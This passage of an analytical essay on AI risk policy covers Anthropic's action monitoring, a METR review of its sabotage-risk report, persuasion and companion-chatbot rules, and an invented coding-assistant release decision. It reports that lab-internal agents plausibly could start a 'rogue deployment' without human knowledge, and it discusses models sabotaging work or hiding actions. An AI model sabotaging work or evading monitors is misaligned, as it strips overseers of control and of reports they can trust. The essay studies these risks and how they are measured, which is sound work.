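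Automated checks can replace some of the lost human ones. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitoring system examined each action before it ran. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. A second system flagged transcripts for review, and human reviewers received about 50 urgent cases a week. These figures cover only what the monitors caught, so a developer would have to plant known bad actions to learn what they miss.

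A company can use an AI agent heavily and still manage without it, but a company that has become dependent on the agent can't easily stop using it. If Anthropic discovered that a model was sabotaging its work, it could switch the model off, but only if enough staff could still do the work and find the damage. None of the published measures covers whether staff could do this.

Anthropic raised its rating for this threat from "very low" to "low" in August, according to ai.rud.is. By then, it had added two routes to harm that it had not listed for Mythos Preview, through other AI developers and through major governments. It knows much less about reliance there than in its own offices. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report,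 so they could judge its reasoning but not the data behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing.

METR had better access for an earlier study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including private information about how the companies use their own models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the study's conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

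Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Verma and Tkeshelashvili object that clients choose a guide, whereas the public is more like passengers on a plane that AI helps to fly. Their objection applies most strongly to practical dependence, since a patient, for example, has no say in which assistant the hospital uses.

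### Persuasion and companionship

None of the three companies' frameworks has a threshold for emotional dependence, and they differ on persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy, but the April 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The new version sets thresholds only for dangers that are, among other things, severe, measurable and either sudden or impossible to repair.

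Persuasion fits those criteria badly if its effects fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, most of the AI's effect had gone within 5 to 10 months. But someone trying to sway an election needs the effect to last only until polling day. Google DeepMind took the opposite course in September 2025 and added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm at scale. This is hard to measure, as the results of the company's experiments on Gemini differed by subject and country.

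Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks and leaves persuasion to its usage rules and research on society. Manipulation appears in the policy only where a developer should show that a misaligned system is not inclined to manipulate people.

European regulators count manipulation as a serious risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess:

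- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions

The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, the European Commission may consider how many people use a model when deciding whether it poses systemic risk, and it presumes a high impact on the market once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A model could therefore come under stricter rules because more businesses adopted it, even if its abilities stayed the same.

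Emotional dependence falls mainly under consumer protection. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help.

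Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 went further, requiring providers of AI services that imitate human personalities to assess users' emotions and dependence and to intervene in extreme cases. Providers also had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. This reminder would miss many heavy users. Someone who spread two hours a day, the average for Character.AI, over six visits would never see it. Measuring dependence directly would catch more of them, but it would require companies to monitor users' feelings closely, and the classifiers described earlier would make many mistakes.

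These laws protect individual users, and the companies' frameworks deal with catastrophes, so neither covers most practical dependence. If thousands of businesses could no longer repair their own software, no single user would have suffered the sort of harm that SB 243 covers, and the companies' thresholds would apply only if a model could exploit the situation.

### An invented release decision

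Suppose a company has a coding assistant with 1 million users and expects 2 million within a year. A new version raises the assistant's pass rate on held-out coding tasks from 50% to 62% in the same harness. The company has promised to block exploit writing once a model builds complete exploits in 10% of attempts on a standard set of known flaws. The old version did so in 2% of attempts.

The company cannot determine from published transfer ratios whether the new version has crossed that line. At the ratio of 0.33 from the office-work experiment, a 12-point gain in coding would add 4 points on exploits, for a score of 6%. At 1.24, the highest ratio from the small text worlds, it would add 15 points, for a score of 17%. The company has to run the test, with safeguards off and the best harness available.

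If 9 of 250 attempts succeed, the score is 3.6%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 7%, entirely below the threshold. If 20 succeed, the score is 8%, with an interval of about 5% to 12%, and the company would have to treat the threshold as crossed or run more attempts. With 80 successes in 1,000 attempts, the interval would end just below 10%. Attempts on the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, so the true intervals are somewhat wider.

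Even at 3.6%, the danger has grown by more than the score suggests. If one user in 100,000 tries once to write an exploit, the old version's 10 such users would have 0.2 successes on average, while the new version's 20 would have 0.72, or 3.6 times as many. About half of that increase comes from having more users. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once 52% of the time, compared with 33% before.

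The company also has to estimate how many ordinary errors get past its users. Here, each user accepts 100 changes a week. The old version makes 2 serious errors per 1,000 changes and the new one makes 1.5.

| Per week | Old version | New version, same checking | New version, less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 million | 200 million | 200 million |
| Serious errors made | 200,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
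| Share that users catch | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Errors that get through | 140,000 | 210,000 | 240,000 |
| Errors that get through per 1,000 changes | 1.4 | 1.05 | 1.2 |

The new version lets through fewer errors per change but more in total, which is not necessarily a reason to hold it back. If the million new users had written the same amount of code by hand and let through 1.4 errors per 1,000 changes, the total without the new version would have been 280,000 errors. But one assistant may repeat the same flaw in thousands of programs, where people writing by hand would have made different mistakes, and a single attack could then reach all of those programs.

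The new version is worse per change only if users catch fewer than about 7% of its errors. That could happen, since the refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands fell to about 5% late in a session.

The company could use these measurements to decide:

| What to measure | How | Result that would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit writing | At least 250 attempts, safeguards off | An interval that reaches 10%: block exploit requests before release |
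| Other dangerous abilities | Tests in biology, cryptography and persuasion, with many attempts per task | A threshold crossed, or a jump nobody can explain: delay release until experts have examined it |
| Conduct | Realistic long tasks, then review of transcripts from staged internal use | Any case of hiding actions or evading restrictions: no unsupervised mode until fixed |
| Checking | Planted errors, with users randomly given the old or new version | Users catch under 7%: add an automatic reviewer before wide release |
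| Work without the assistant | Repair tasks with the assistant switched off, for teams in random order | Teams that run critical services cannot make urgent repairs: require a tested fallback before selling to them |
| Emotional dependence | Questionnaires and time spent on personal chats, with a comparison group | Clear distress or withdrawal from other people: change the assistant's manner and retest |

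The last row probably matters little for a coding assistant. But people do talk to general-purpose assistants about their lives, so the company should find out whether its users do too.

If the new version passes, the company could first release it to a random 5% of users and see whether they check its work less than other users check the old version's. Tests before release cannot show this because users have not yet learned to trust the new version. The company should also repeat the whole assessment when the assistant reaches 2 million users, or sooner if hospitals or power companies start to rely on it, even if the model hasn't changed.
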